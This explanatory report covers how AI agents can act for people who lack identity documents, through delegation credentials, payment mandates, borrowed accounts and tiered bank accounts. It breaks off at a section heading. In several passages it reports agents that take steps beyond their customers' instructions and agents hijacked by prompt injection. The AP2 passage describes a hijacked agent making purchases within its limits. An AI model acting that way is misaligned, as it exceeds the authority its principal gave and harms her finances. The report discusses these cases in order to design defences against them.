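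## Tying the agent's authority to the person

A bank that accepts the woman's registration card still has no evidence that she told her agent to do anything. Banks have started to notice that many people get around this by giving the agent their password.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that large US banks were finding AI agents they had not vetted inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. In other cases, agents phoned call centres or took steps that did not seem to follow from the customer's instructions. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. The article relies on unnamed sources and gives no count of affected accounts. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI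 agents" on its platforms.

### What a shared password hides

When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank's records show only the customer. The bank can't see which agent it is dealing with, whether she asked for a particular payment, or what limits she set. One executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell an agent with the customer's permission from one that had broken in. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports that 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries. The figures come from Darwinium, which sells fraud detection.

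A second login step, such as a code sent by email or text, may not help. Akoya (2026), which sells banks an alternative to password sharing, points out that an agent with access to the customer's messages may be able to enter the code without the customer.

A password also gives the agent far more power than it needs. The woman in the invented case might want her agent to pay 15 dollars for electricity, but with her password it could empty the account. To stop it, she would have to change the password, which would also lock out any other software that uses it. If the bank noticed the agent and froze the account, she would have to prove who she is again, which is much harder for her than for a customer with a passport.

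Most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. This lets an agent see a balance but not move money, as budgeting apps already do. The agent could then help the woman plan her spending, but it couldn't pay her rent.

### Authenticated delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to show its authority without a password. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. The design extends two widely used protocols. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar app reads someone's flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way to log in through an identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with"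 button.

The process works as follows:

1. The person logs in to the identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed record of information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the same provider. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can also describe what it can and cannot do. The operator's software could handle this step in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens by their hashes (short codes that change if anyone alters the original). It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has revoked it.
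4. The agent presents the tokens to a service. The service verifies them through the identity provider and checks that the request is within the permitted scope.

If the agent changed a 15-dollar limit to 150 dollars, her signature would no longer match and the service would reject the token.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks and limiting the resources it can use. Ordinary software can't easily check whether a given payment is part of a task like "pay my bills", but it can check exactly which account or payee is involved. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because even an agent that someone has tricked can't use an account its token doesn't cover.

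Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in their survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, that information can influence an agent's decisions without giving it any authority. If the landlord writes that the rent has gone up to 80 dollars, the agent may have good reason to believe him, but his message can't raise the woman's 60-dollar limit. Permission for one step also doesn't extend to the next. An agent allowed to read her lease isn't necessarily allowed to send it to an outside translation service.

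Agents also delegate work to other agents. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that an agent can pass on with fewer permissions but not with more. The woman's agent could let a second agent read her electricity bill and check the arithmetic, but it couldn't let that agent spend more than the 15 dollars she allowed.

### Expiry and revocation

An expiry date ends the agent's permission even if the person forgets about it or can't get online. Revocation can stop an agent sooner, but only if services check for it. If a shop updates its list of revoked credentials once a day, an agent could keep using a revoked credential there for up to 24 hours. Checking before every payment avoids this delay but requires a connection each time.

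Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent can continue after the first one's plan has changed, and that a queued action can outlast its approval. They also describe a method for cancelling one link in a network of permissions, under which an agent shared by several people keeps its access as long as one independent permission remains valid. If the woman and her brother used the same agent, she could withdraw her permission without interrupting his, though the agent would then have to stop using her money.

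Some firms already offer a simpler control. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the brokerage Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account and lets the customer shut the agent off with one tap. But the customer bears the risk, so the button protects her only if she notices the problem in time.

### The alternative built on verifiable credentials

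In the OpenID design, the person needs an account with an identity provider that the service trusts. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, digital statements about a person or an agent that any organisation can sign. The holder keeps the credential and can show a service only the parts it needs. The service can check the signature without always contacting a central provider.

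Signed statements could suit people without papers. A refugee agency could sign a statement that it enrolled the holder of a certain key in person on a certain date, and the holder could show it to a landlord without revealing their date of birth. But services would have to do more work to support revocation and renewal on a large scale, for which OpenID Connect already has well-tested tools. South and colleagues expect a mixture of signed statements and OpenID Connect to be the most practical.

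Their design can start from an email account, a stronger form of digital identity or an account within an organisation. The woman could start with an email account because it doesn't require a passport. But this shows only that somebody controls the account, and on a shared phone that person could be her brother.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Payment companies have developed similar ideas into detailed specifications. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and released version 0.2 on April 28, 2026. According to PPC Land, this version added support for payments an agent makes while the person is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, including passkeys. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shopping standard, supports AP2.

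AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls its signed permissions mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the wallet provider and payment companies check it. If the person is present, she approves the exact basket and price. If she is away, the process takes longer:

1. The agent repeats the task back to her and drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits but no final basket.
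2. A separate screen, which AP2 calls a trusted surface, shows her the limits. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This screen must run ordinary software, not an AI model.
3. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent that copies them can't use them.
4. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the merchant signs the basket. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that basket and price.
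5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and limits before the payment goes through, and they return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent is hijacked by instructions in text it reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still buy poor-quality shoes, but not for more than the limit or from a shop that isn't on the list. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates last one hour.

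The documentation says less about cancelling a mandate early. It recommends that the agent's software let people manage their active mandates, but treats managing them through a separate wallet or bank app as out of scope. A person who has stopped trusting her agent might therefore have to use that agent's own software to cancel its permission.

AP2 offers two ways to establish trust in a mandate. In the first, an outside organisation gives the person a credential in advance, and merchants trust that issuer. The documentation's example is a payment credential that reveals the last four digits of a card. In the second, merchants trust the agent's operator to obtain the person's consent and sign for her, so she doesn't need a credential of her own. AP2 also mentions a possible future method, in which merchants trust the person's own key directly.

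### Visa, Mastercard and the card issuer's check

Under Visa's narrower Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so that the merchant can check that the agent is genuine. The online comparison *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts this with AP2, which also records what the person agreed to buy and under what conditions.

Mastercard's agent tokens replace a card number with a substitute tied to a particular agent, so the agent never holds the real number. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which links a person to a cryptographic key, often through her device. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 sets out what the person has authorised, while Verifiable Intent turns that authorisation into evidence that merchants, card networks and card issuers can each check. Both are now with the FIDO Alliance.

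EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Meta, Stripe, Walmart and others are working on a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses (PYMNTS, *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses*, 2026). PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026).

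All the card schemes start with an identity check that the card issuer has already done. This is sensible for most customers because shops don't have to check them again. But the woman can't use these schemes to get her first account, because an issuer must accept her before she has a card for the agent to use.

### Know-your-agent schemes

"Know your agent" is a loose term, modelled on know your customer, for checks on who runs an agent and what authority it has. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a commercial version that their company, ChainIT, has designed. Its record of an agent's authority lists:

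- the person or organisation granting the authority, and the registered agent
- the permitted purpose, counterparties and types of transaction
- limits on each payment and on the total
- the period of validity and the conditions for revoking it
- when the agent must ask a person, and whether it may pass its authority on.

ChainIT is also designed to stop simultaneous payments from exceeding a spending limit. Suppose an agent has 15 dollars left and sends two 15-dollar payments at once. If the system checks both before it records either, both will pass. ChainIT sets the money aside before approving a payment, so the second request fails. It also checks the agent's current status at each transaction, but may accept a recent copy of that status depending on the level of risk.

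ChainIT verifies individuals against an "authoritative source" and with biometrics. A state register is the obvious authoritative source. Whether a refugee agency's register would qualify probably depends on what each relying party accepts.

Other proposals could better accommodate people without a legal identity. One Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses decentralized identifiers and doesn't rely on a central identity provider. People can generally create these identifiers themselves, so the woman wouldn't need anyone's permission. A July 2026 draft by IETF contributors (IETF, 2026) proposes many "Root Authorities" instead of one. A refugee agency could in principle become one if it met the scheme's conditions. A third proposal, *Draft Specification · AAP/1.0*, has four levels of trust, the lowest of which is anonymous, and lets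 a service sign permissions for its own use. These are early drafts, and it isn't clear that any large bank or shop will adopt them.

### Where each chain of trust starts

A delegation credential can't make up for a weak identity check. If an impostor enrols under the woman's name, every later signature may still be valid. The table shows whose assertions a relying party ultimately depends on.

| Scheme | Where trust in the person starts | Prospects without a state document |
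|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | An email account, a stronger digital identity or an account within an organisation | Possible with email, but it proves little |
| AP2, credential from an issuer | The issuer, such as a bank | Possible once an issuer accepts her |
| AP2, trusted operator | The agent's operator | Depends on how the operator enrols people and which merchants trust it |
| Visa and Mastercard | The card issuer's identity check | Possible only once she has a card |
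| ChainIT | An authoritative source and biometrics | Uncertain |
| Decentralized identifiers | A key she can create herself | Possible, but shows only that the same key is in use |

AP2 leaves the enrolment of all users outside its scope, so it neither excludes a user without a state document nor gives a bank a reason to accept her. South and colleagues' email option and the anonymous level in *Draft Specification · AAP/1.0* let her take part without identity documents, but neither establishes who she is. To enrol her, an identity service would have to combine one of these specifications with separate rules for checking her identity, such as the British rules on vouching.

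### A delegation credential that starts with a vouch

Suppose the woman has rented the room for 60 dollars a month. An identity service has enrolled her after a teacher vouched for her, and a mobile-wallet provider has given her a small account in her own name. She wants her agent to pay the rent for the next three months. The credential could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | Reference number and date; a teacher vouched for her in person and staff photographed her; date of birth not verified |
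| Principal | Her public key, without her name |
| Agent | The operator's name, the agent's identifier and its public key |
| Permitted action | Pay rent from this wallet |
| Payee | The landlord's account only |
| Limits | 60 dollars per payment, one payment a month, 180 dollars in total |
| Dates | January 1 to March 31, 2027 |
| Not permitted | Borrowing, adding payees or passing the authority to another agent |
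| Ask her first | Any change in the rent or in the landlord's account details |
| Revocation | A web address where services check its status; a phone number and an office where she can cancel it |
| Signature | Made with her private key, which a separate PIN protects |

The enrolment field matters most to a cautious relying party because it shows how the service checked her and what it did not verify. A bank that must confirm a date of birth would know to ask for more evidence, while the landlord may be satisfied. The wallet provider has her name in its own records, so the credential doesn't need to disclose it to others.

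She should sign a second credential for electricity, with a limit of 15 dollars a month and 45 dollars in total. One credential for both payees would be simpler, but under AP2 a monthly limit applies to the whole mandate, so the electricity payment on the 5th would fail after the agent paid the rent on the 1st. A shared limit of 60 dollars per payment would also let the agent pay four times the intended limit for electricity. With separate credentials, the agent can spend at most 75 dollars a month, or about 42% of her wages, and only on these two bills.

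Most of the fields correspond to fields in AP2, including the payee, the dates, the agent's key, the limit per payment and the total budget. However, AP2's documentation defines the limit per payment in cents, while its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. A developer who entered both in cents would turn a budget of 180 dollars into 18,000. In this case the other limits would still hold the agent to three payments of 60 dollars, which is a good reason to set more than one limit.

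AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but a merchant's system must reject any limit it doesn't recognise, so a special rule such as "no late fees" could stop the rent from getting paid. Under AP2, the merchant is also supposed to sign a digital basket, which an electricity company might manage but a landlord with one spare room probably wouldn't. For rent, the wallet provider may find it easier to check the credential itself and then send an ordinary payment.

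A pseudonymous version would replace the enrolment field with something like "no identity check; the landlord has known this key since October 2026". It would show the landlord that the person who gave the instruction holds the same key as before, which may be enough for him, though not for a bank.

### A shared or lost phone

If the woman's brother can unlock her key on their shared phone, he may be able to approve a new credential with a higher limit and himself as the payee. The wallet provider would see her key and her device, as if she had approved it herself.

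She therefore needs to protect her own key more carefully than the agent's. Someone who steals only the agent's key can only pay her landlord and her electricity company, up to 75 dollars a month, while someone who can use her key can write new permissions. In addition to the separate PIN, the provider could require her to add new payees at an office or on a video call. She would rarely add payees, so the inconvenience would be small.

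If a person loses her phone, the agent may keep running on the operator's servers, so it could still pay her rent on time. But if the phone was stolen, she needs a quick way to cancel both the credential and her own key without it. The provider should let her do this in person, or from any telephone using a code she keeps on paper.

Cancelling an agent's permission should require less evidence than granting it. If somebody cancels the credential maliciously, the person the agent serves may have to pay her rent by hand that month. If the provider refuses her genuine request to cancel because she has no passport, she could lose everything in the wallet.

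### Consent without reading the screen

AP2 relies on a person reading the trusted screen before she approves a mandate. If she can't read, or can't read the language on the screen, her fingerprint shows that she touched the phone but not that she understood the mandate.

The trusted screen should read the terms aloud itself, using fixed sentences in her language with only the names, amounts and dates filled in, such as "Your agent may pay your landlord up to 60 dollars each month until March 31." Having the agent read them would undermine the purpose of a separate screen. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and a hijacked agent could say "fifteen dollars" while the screen showed 150.

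She could then say the amount and the payee in her own words before approving. This takes longer, but she would need to do it only when she grants or changes a permission, not for every payment. A relative can help translate, but preferably not one who would receive any of the money. For larger amounts, the provider could have a staff member explain the terms by phone.

### Turning a vague instruction into permissions

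People tend to give instructions such as "take care of my bills", which a payment system can't enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instruction into precise rules, which the person then reviews, corrects and approves. Ordinary software would then enforce the approved rules. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the model's translation to future work.

The woman's agent might find three regular bills in the messages on her phone: rent, electricity and a 10-dollar phone plan. The phone plan is her brother's, but the draft permissions would include it unless the agent asked or she noticed. The agent should therefore present each payee separately and state where it found the bill. It should not add a general permission for "other household expenses" just to avoid asking her again.

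The system can ask her about questions that come up later, such as whether to pay a late fee, but South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people faced with frequent requests approve them without looking. The agent could ask about new payees and higher amounts, and send a notice after routine payments.

A precise permission can also become outdated. If she moves out in February, her credential still allows a rent payment in March. The agent should cancel the permission when it learns that she is leaving, or at least check with her before the next payment. If the credential expires in March, she could lose one month's rent, but she could lose much more if it lasted a year.

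### Getting back in without papers

A bank customer who loses her phone can often recover her account by showing a passport or entering a code sent to her number. The woman has no passport, and the number belongs to a phone that she shares or has just lost. She needs to arrange another recovery method when she enrols, because she may have no way to prove later that the account is hers.

The best method is to repeat the check she passed when she enrolled. The identity service can compare her face with the photograph taken then, or a refugee agency can match her fingerprints with its register. The service should then cancel the old key, issue a new one and ask her to sign new credentials for her agent. It shouldn't simply transfer the old permissions, since a thief may have created some of them.

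If the service has no photograph or biometric record of her, she could name three people in advance who can confirm that a recovery request comes from her. Requiring two of them to agree is a reasonable compromise. Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has an 80% chance of being reachable that day and a 5% chance of being fooled by an impostor. At least two would then be reachable about 90% of the time, and an impostor would have about a 0.7% chance of fooling at least two. Her employer, her teacher friend and a shelter worker would be better choices than three relatives whom her brother could persuade. A waiting period of a day or two before large payments would give her time to object to a false request.

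A purely pseudonymous key is harder to replace, because the service never recorded who held it. The landlord could still help, since he knows her face. She can visit him, explain that she has lost her phone and give him a new public key.

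## When the account holder is not the person the agent serves

Face checks and signatures work best when the person who enrolled is also the person the agent works for. People without papers often can't enroll themselves, so they borrow a relative's bank account or SIM card, or have a caseworker or employer deal with the bank for them. The bank can then carry out every check correctly and still know nothing about the person whose wages are in the account.

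Suppose no bank or wallet provider will accept the woman in the invented case. Her brother, who has a residence permit, lets her use his account, and her employer starts paying her 180 dollars a month into it. There are now four roles to keep apart:

- The named holder is the brother. The bank owes the whole balance to him.
- The person giving instructions is the woman, through her agent.
- The person whose money it is varies. The 180 dollars is hers and his wages are his, but the bank sees a single balance.
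- The person harmed if something goes wrong could be either of them. If he spends her wages, she can't pay her rent. If her agent overdraws the account, he owes the bank.

A customer with her own account usually fills all four roles. Here the brother holds the account, so he would correctly pass a face scan from the bank. But the scan wouldn't show that he knows about a payment to his sister's landlord, or that she agreed to let him withdraw cash an hour later.

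### How common borrowing is

The best figures are for SIM cards. *The Digital Lives of Refugees*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA with UNHCR, draws on nearly 3,000 survey interviews and 55 focus groups in Jordanian cities, the Kiziba camp in Rwanda and the Bidi Bidi settlement in Uganda. A third of refugees with a SIM said it was not in their own name. This was less common among local people, at 22% around Bidi Bidi and 12% around Kiziba. The survey dates from 2019 and covers only three places, and some people may not have wanted to admit to using a SIM in someone else's name.

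UNHCR's *Enhancing Livelihoods through the Power of Mobile* (2019) quotes a refugee who said that most people in the group registered SIMs in friends' names because they had proof of residence but not the required refugee ID. UNHCR's *Displaced and Disconnected* (2019) examined 20 countries and found that in most of them, displaced people faced legal barriers to getting a SIM or an account in their own name. The rules differ by country, so before its principal uses a SIM or account in someone else's name, an agent can start with the country reports in UNHCR's *Displaced and Disconnected* (2022), though it should check that they are still current.

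Comparable figures for bank accounts borrowed by refugees or undocumented people are hard to find. People who break a bank's terms have little reason to say so in a survey. The SIM figure is a poor substitute, because lending someone a bank account is riskier than lending a SIM. But a mobile money wallet usually belongs to the SIM's registered owner, so someone who borrows a SIM may be borrowing an account as well.

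### What borrowing costs

Some account holders charge for the use of their name. In 2019 The New York Times reported that couriers in France were renting their delivery-app accounts to undocumented migrants for 30% to 50% of the earnings. If the woman paid 30% of her wages to borrow a bank account, it would cost her 54 dollars a month, almost as much as her room.

A brother who holds a woman's money in his account may charge her nothing, but she would still depend on him. He can withdraw everything, and she would then have to prove how much of it was hers. His creditors might claim the balance, or the bank might freeze it if he died. A SIM registered in someone else's name carries a similar risk, because that person can ask the phone company for a replacement card and start receiving the codes for her accounts.

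Borrowing an account can also give someone else control over her. PICUM's *A Worker is a Worker* (2020), which covers 15 EU countries, describes employers who threaten to report undocumented workers to the immigration authorities if they ask for the pay they are owed. The law protects these workers' rights, but filing a complaint can put them at risk of deportation. JCWI's *Work It Out* (2024) lists the lack of safe ways to report abuse as one cause of exploitation in the United Kingdom. Both reports are about work rather than borrowed accounts, but an employer who also controls the account that receives a worker's wages has even more power over her, and a relative who knows her immigration status can make the same threat.

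### Beneficial owners, straw men and mules

When the agent pays rent with the woman's wages, held in the brother's account, she is arguably the beneficial owner, and a bank that knew this would have to identify her.

Her brother can look after her wages without laundering money, but if he conceals her from the bank, he becomes a straw man, someone who lends his name to hide the real owner. How likely the bank is to ask him who owns the money depends on the country. Swiss banks have customers name the beneficial owner on a declaration called Form A, and deliberately giving a false answer is a crime. US banks have to look for the people behind companies but generally don't have to ask an individual whether some of his money belongs to a relative. The executive order of May 2026 may lead them to ask more often, because it treats nominee accounts as a warning sign.

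Even if the siblings hide nothing, the account may look like a mule account, an account in one person's name that criminals use to move money. Suppose the brother told his bank that he earns 220 dollars a month. Now 400 dollars arrives from two employers, one of which he has never mentioned. Software pays a landlord at an address where he doesn't live, and he withdraws 105 dollars for his sister the next day. Criminals like accounts with a genuine, verified holder, and they tend to move money on quickly. The bank can't see that the second employer pays a seamstress or that the cash goes to her.

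If the bank becomes suspicious, it may freeze his wages along with hers. FATF's standards forbid it to tell customers that it has reported them, so the siblings might never learn why. In the UK, a bank that concludes he was a money mule can record this in a shared fraud database, where the entry can stay for up to six years and make it hard for him to open another account.

The brother should therefore contact the bank before her first wages arrive. He can explain in writing whose money it is, how much to expect and who pays it, and attach a payslip. The bank may refuse, since many banks restrict a personal account to the holder's own use, but he would probably keep his account. The arrangement becomes dishonest if he stays silent and later tells the bank that both wages are his.

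### Lawful ways to act for someone else

The law allows several ways to act openly for another person, but most of those that involve a bank account require the bank to verify the represented person's identity.

| Arrangement | How it works | Is it open to someone without papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | She authorises her brother to sign a lease or collect her wages | Often, outside banks, though she may need a notary |
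| Permission to operate his account | He asks his bank to let her make payments | Rarely, because the bank must verify her |
| Joint account | Both are customers, and either can usually withdraw everything | Only if the bank accepts her evidence |
| Extra card on his account | He remains the customer and pays whatever she spends | Sometimes |
| Account he holds openly for her | He is the customer, and the bank records her as beneficial owner | Possibly |
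| Supported account with a court-appointed deputy or official payee | Someone manages money for a person who can't do so | No, if her only difficulty is a lack of papers |
| Organisation's account with sub-users | A charity or agency is the customer and gives each person a card or balance | Often, where one exists |

An account that the brother holds openly for his sister may be more promising than a joint account. FATF asks only for "reasonable measures" to verify a beneficial owner, a looser standard than it sets for customers. A bank that wouldn't accept her refugee-agency card as identification for a customer might accept it for a beneficial owner. But national rules can be stricter, and the bank would still owe the money to her brother.

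An extra card is simpler. In the United States, the identification rule generally applies to the person who opens an account, not to someone he later adds as a card user. Card issuers usually still ask for the user's name and date of birth. The card lets her pay but gives her no rights to the balance.

Organisational accounts can serve people whom no bank would accept individually. In Jordan, for example, refugees have collected UNHCR's cash aid from a bank's cash machines by scanning their irises, without opening accounts. But these accounts often can't receive wages, and the organisation may be able to see what people spend or cut off their access. A caseworker who helps a client with money should have written authority for specific tasks and should never keep the client's money in the caseworker's own account.

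### Whose instructions the AI model follows

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "principals" more broadly than agency law does, to mean everyone whose instructions its model Claude should act on: Anthropic itself, the operators that build products on Claude, and users. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests of third parties but doesn't require it to follow their orders. If a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

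OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions in a similar order, with OpenAI first, then developers, then users. Quoted text and web search results have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction gives them some. OpenAI has since revised the Spec, including on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with an older one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

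These rankings don't identify the person typing. If the brother uses the shared phone to type into his sister's app, the model gives his messages the same authority as hers. The model may detect something odd, but the app has to tell the siblings apart, for example with a separate PIN for each.

The rankings also favour whoever supplies the agent. If an employer gives its workers an agent for managing their wages, the employer's instructions rank above the workers'. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's instructions and that the two may have different goals. Anthropic limits what operators can do. For instance, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. A worker would still be safer with an agent that her employer doesn't control.

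Anthropic's rules are more direct about honesty towards outsiders such as banks. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through statements that are technically true but misleading. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's reason, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as these systems become more capable and influential.

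OpenAI's rules may protect a bank less directly. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" was a user-level default, which users can explicitly override. The current version makes honesty one of five core values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows and does. The strongest obstacle to lying to a bank is probably the top-level rules, which nobody can override. Mowshowitz notes that these now put more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, and lying to a bank about who its customer is can be a crime. Under the new version, models also should not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not submit a false application shouldn't ask another agent to submit it.

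OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a bank can't treat a developer's published rules as evidence that a particular agent told it the truth.

### When the holder and the user disagree

The developers' rules suggest how the woman's agent should treat her brother. It takes instructions from her. As the account holder, he can limit what it does with his account or stop it altogether, but he can't tell it how to spend her money. The largest payment it should make is

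min(H, I, B)

where H is the most the holder allows, I is the amount she has instructed it to pay, and B is how much of her money remains. Suppose her brother allows payments of up to 100 dollars, and she has 105 dollars left after rent and electricity. If she asks the agent to pay a 120-dollar deposit, it should pay nothing yet, because the deposit exceeds both his limit and her share of the balance. To know B, the agent must keep its own record of her wages and payments.

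Suppose the siblings argue and he withdraws his permission. The agent should stop using the account at once, even though 105 dollars of her money is still in it. Moving the money out with access he has cancelled would look like theft to the bank, and he might well report it. The agent can instead draft a request that he hand over the money, attach the record of her wages, and ask her employer to pay her in cash from now on.

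The agent may receive a message on the shared phone that the landlord has a new account number. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a similar example from OpenAI's new Model Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The woman's agent should also ask first and require her PIN, because her brother or a stranger could have sent the message.

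The agent must also be careful about what it reveals. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI wants its models to consider whether information that suits a private conversation belongs in a message to others. In the Spec's example, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not disclose this when drafting a message to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't show a notice about saving for a new flat on the lock screen of a shared phone. But the brother is entitled to see payments from his own account, so the agent should warn his sister that they will appear on his statement.

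### When someone may be forcing her

A transfer of all the woman's money to a new payee should make the agent cautious, but it doesn't prove coercion. She may want to help her brother. Anthropic tells Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives while considering their long-term wellbeing. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as having the model raise its concerns without substituting its judgement for the user's.

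Most of the agent's suspicions of coercion will probably be wrong. Suppose 2% of unusual requests involve coercion, and the agent flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 unusual requests, it would flag 16 coerced ones and 98 innocent ones, so about six in seven flags would be false alarms.

The agent should therefore start with low-risk, reversible steps. It can hold the unusual payment for a day, keep paying the rent, and ask her to confirm. However, the person forcing her may be holding the phone, so when she sets up the agent, she could name someone she trusts to check with her face to face. She could also choose a second PIN that delays every payment to a new payee. The agent wouldn't have to explain the delay, but it shouldn't falsely report that the payment has gone through.

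It also shouldn't contact the police or immigration authorities without her agreement. Abusers often threaten to do this, and the agent could carry out the threat for them. It can offer her contact details for a migrant-rights group or a domestic-violence service when it has good reason to think she is alone. If the account holder is the person forcing her, stopping one payment won't help much, because he can withdraw the money himself. The agent should help her get her next wages paid somewhere else.

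### When she asks the agent to use her brother's identity

The woman might ask her agent to apply for a new account with her brother's residence permit and have him do the face scan. The agent should refuse, even if he is willing and she plans to use the account only for her wages and bills. The bank would believe that he wanted the account for himself, and he would become a straw man. She also couldn't recover the account if they fell out.

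Other requests need more judgement. If a form asks for a number where the bank can reach her, the agent can give the shared phone's number and say that the phone belongs to her brother. If the form asks whether the SIM is in her name, the answer is no. She can buy shoes with her brother's card if he agrees, the card's rules allow it, and the agent names him as the cardholder. The agent doesn't need to tell the shop whose money is paying for the shoes unless the shop asks.

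The agent shouldn't log in with her brother's banking password, even if he offers it. He can pay her landlord himself. She gives him 60 dollars in cash each month, he sets up a regular payment marked "sister's rent", and she asks the landlord for a receipt in her own name.

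## Setting limits, monitoring and refusing

The brother's account is a poor substitute for one in the woman's own name. A bank that isn't sure who she is may still be able to give her a restricted account. A tiered account starts with low limits, which rise as the evidence about its holder grows.

### Starting with the risk instead of the documents

Under FATF's guidance, a bank first assesses the risks, then chooses measures to reduce them, and then applies checks in proportion. The order matters because a limit on the account can reduce the checking it needs.

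In the invented case, the woman might be using a false name, she might lend the account to criminals, or somebody might hijack her agent. If the account is only for her wages, the bank can cap deposits at slightly more than she earns, so that none of these problems could involve much money. Her registration card and a face comparison may then be enough, if national law allows it. Many banks instead require a passport at the start of the application, so they never consider how little a small account would risk.

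A bank doesn't have to repeat this reasoning for every customer. FATF cites the Dutch Association of Banks, which wrote low-, neutral- and high-risk scenarios involving countries on the EU's high-risk list and explained how to handle each. A similar scenario for a customer with a refugee-agency card and local wages under 250 dollars a month could save a clerk from researching an unfamiliar document.

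The bank can combine several kinds of limit:

- **Balance.** This restricts how much a thief could take at once, but not how much passes through. Someone who fills and empties an account with a 200-dollar cap ten times a day can move 2,000 dollars.
- **Monthly flow.** A cap on deposits, withdrawals or both closes that gap.
- **Domestic payments only.** This avoids the extra details that cross-border transfers require, but the woman couldn't send money to her cousin abroad.
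- **Delayed verification.** The bank collects her details at the start and verifies them when the account reaches a threshold. If the threshold were 1,000 dollars in total deposits, her wages would reach it in the sixth month, so her agent should start gathering evidence in the first.
- **Closer monitoring.** The bank accepts weaker evidence at the start and watches the account more carefully afterwards.

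### Real limits in three countries

The table shows the main limits in India, Mexico and Nigeria. Mexico sets its limits in UDIs, a unit whose value in pesos rises with inflation. The rupee conversions use an illustrative rate of 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Account | Limits | Approximate value in dollars | Do wages of 180 dollars a month fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, small account | 50,000 rupees balance; 100,000 in per year; 10,000 out per month | 556; 1,111; 111 | No |
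| Mexico, Level 1 | 750 UDIs in per month; 1,000 balance | 370; 490 | Yes |
| Mexico, Level 2 | 3,000 UDIs in per month | 1,470 | Yes |
| Mexico, Level 3 | 10,000 UDIs in per month | 4,900 | Yes |
| Mexico, Level 4 | None, unless the bank and customer agree on one | – | Yes |
| Nigeria, Tier 1 | 50,000 naira per deposit; 300,000 balance | 36; 219 | Only in five deposits |
| Nigeria, Tier 2 | 100,000 naira per deposit; 500,000 balance | 73; 365 | Only in three deposits |

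### India's small account

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) requires banks to offer the small account as an alternative to the usual identity check. The customer provides a photograph and signs, or gives a thumbprint, in front of a bank officer, so an agent can't open the account by itself. The account can't receive money from abroad unless the bank has fully established the holder's identity.

The rule covers any "individual" and doesn't mention citizenship, although a branch may still hesitate over a foreigner. The time limit is a bigger obstacle. The account lasts 12 months, and the bank can extend it for another 12 only if the holder shows that she has applied for a document on a fixed list, which includes passports, voter cards and proof of an Aadhaar number. For a stateless resident, Aadhaar may be the most realistic choice.

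At 90 rupees to the dollar, the woman's wages come to 16,200 rupees a month. The bank would have to reject her seventh wage payment in a financial year, and she couldn't take out more than 111 dollars a month. But the account could still cover her bills if her employer paid half her wages into it and gave her the rest in cash. Deposits would then total 97,200 rupees a year, just under the cap, and the 90 dollars a month would cover her rent and electricity with 15 dollars left over.

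### Mexico's four levels

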